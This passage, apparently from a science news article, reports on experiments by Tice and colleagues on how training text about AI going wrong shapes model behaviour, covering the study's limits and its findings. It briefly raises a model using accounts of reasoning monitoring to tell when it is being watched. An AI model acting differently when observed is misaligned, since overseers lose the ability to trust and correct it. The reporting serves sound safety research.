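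The experiments have other limits. They had models choose an answer, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. Large commercial models also go through far more post-training than these models did. Because training is so expensive, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

For now, the results give writers little reason to stop describing how AI could go wrong. Developers seem to gain more by adding examples of AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it than by deleting the warnings. However, Tice and colleagues see a case for removing some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model might use it to work out when it is being watched.
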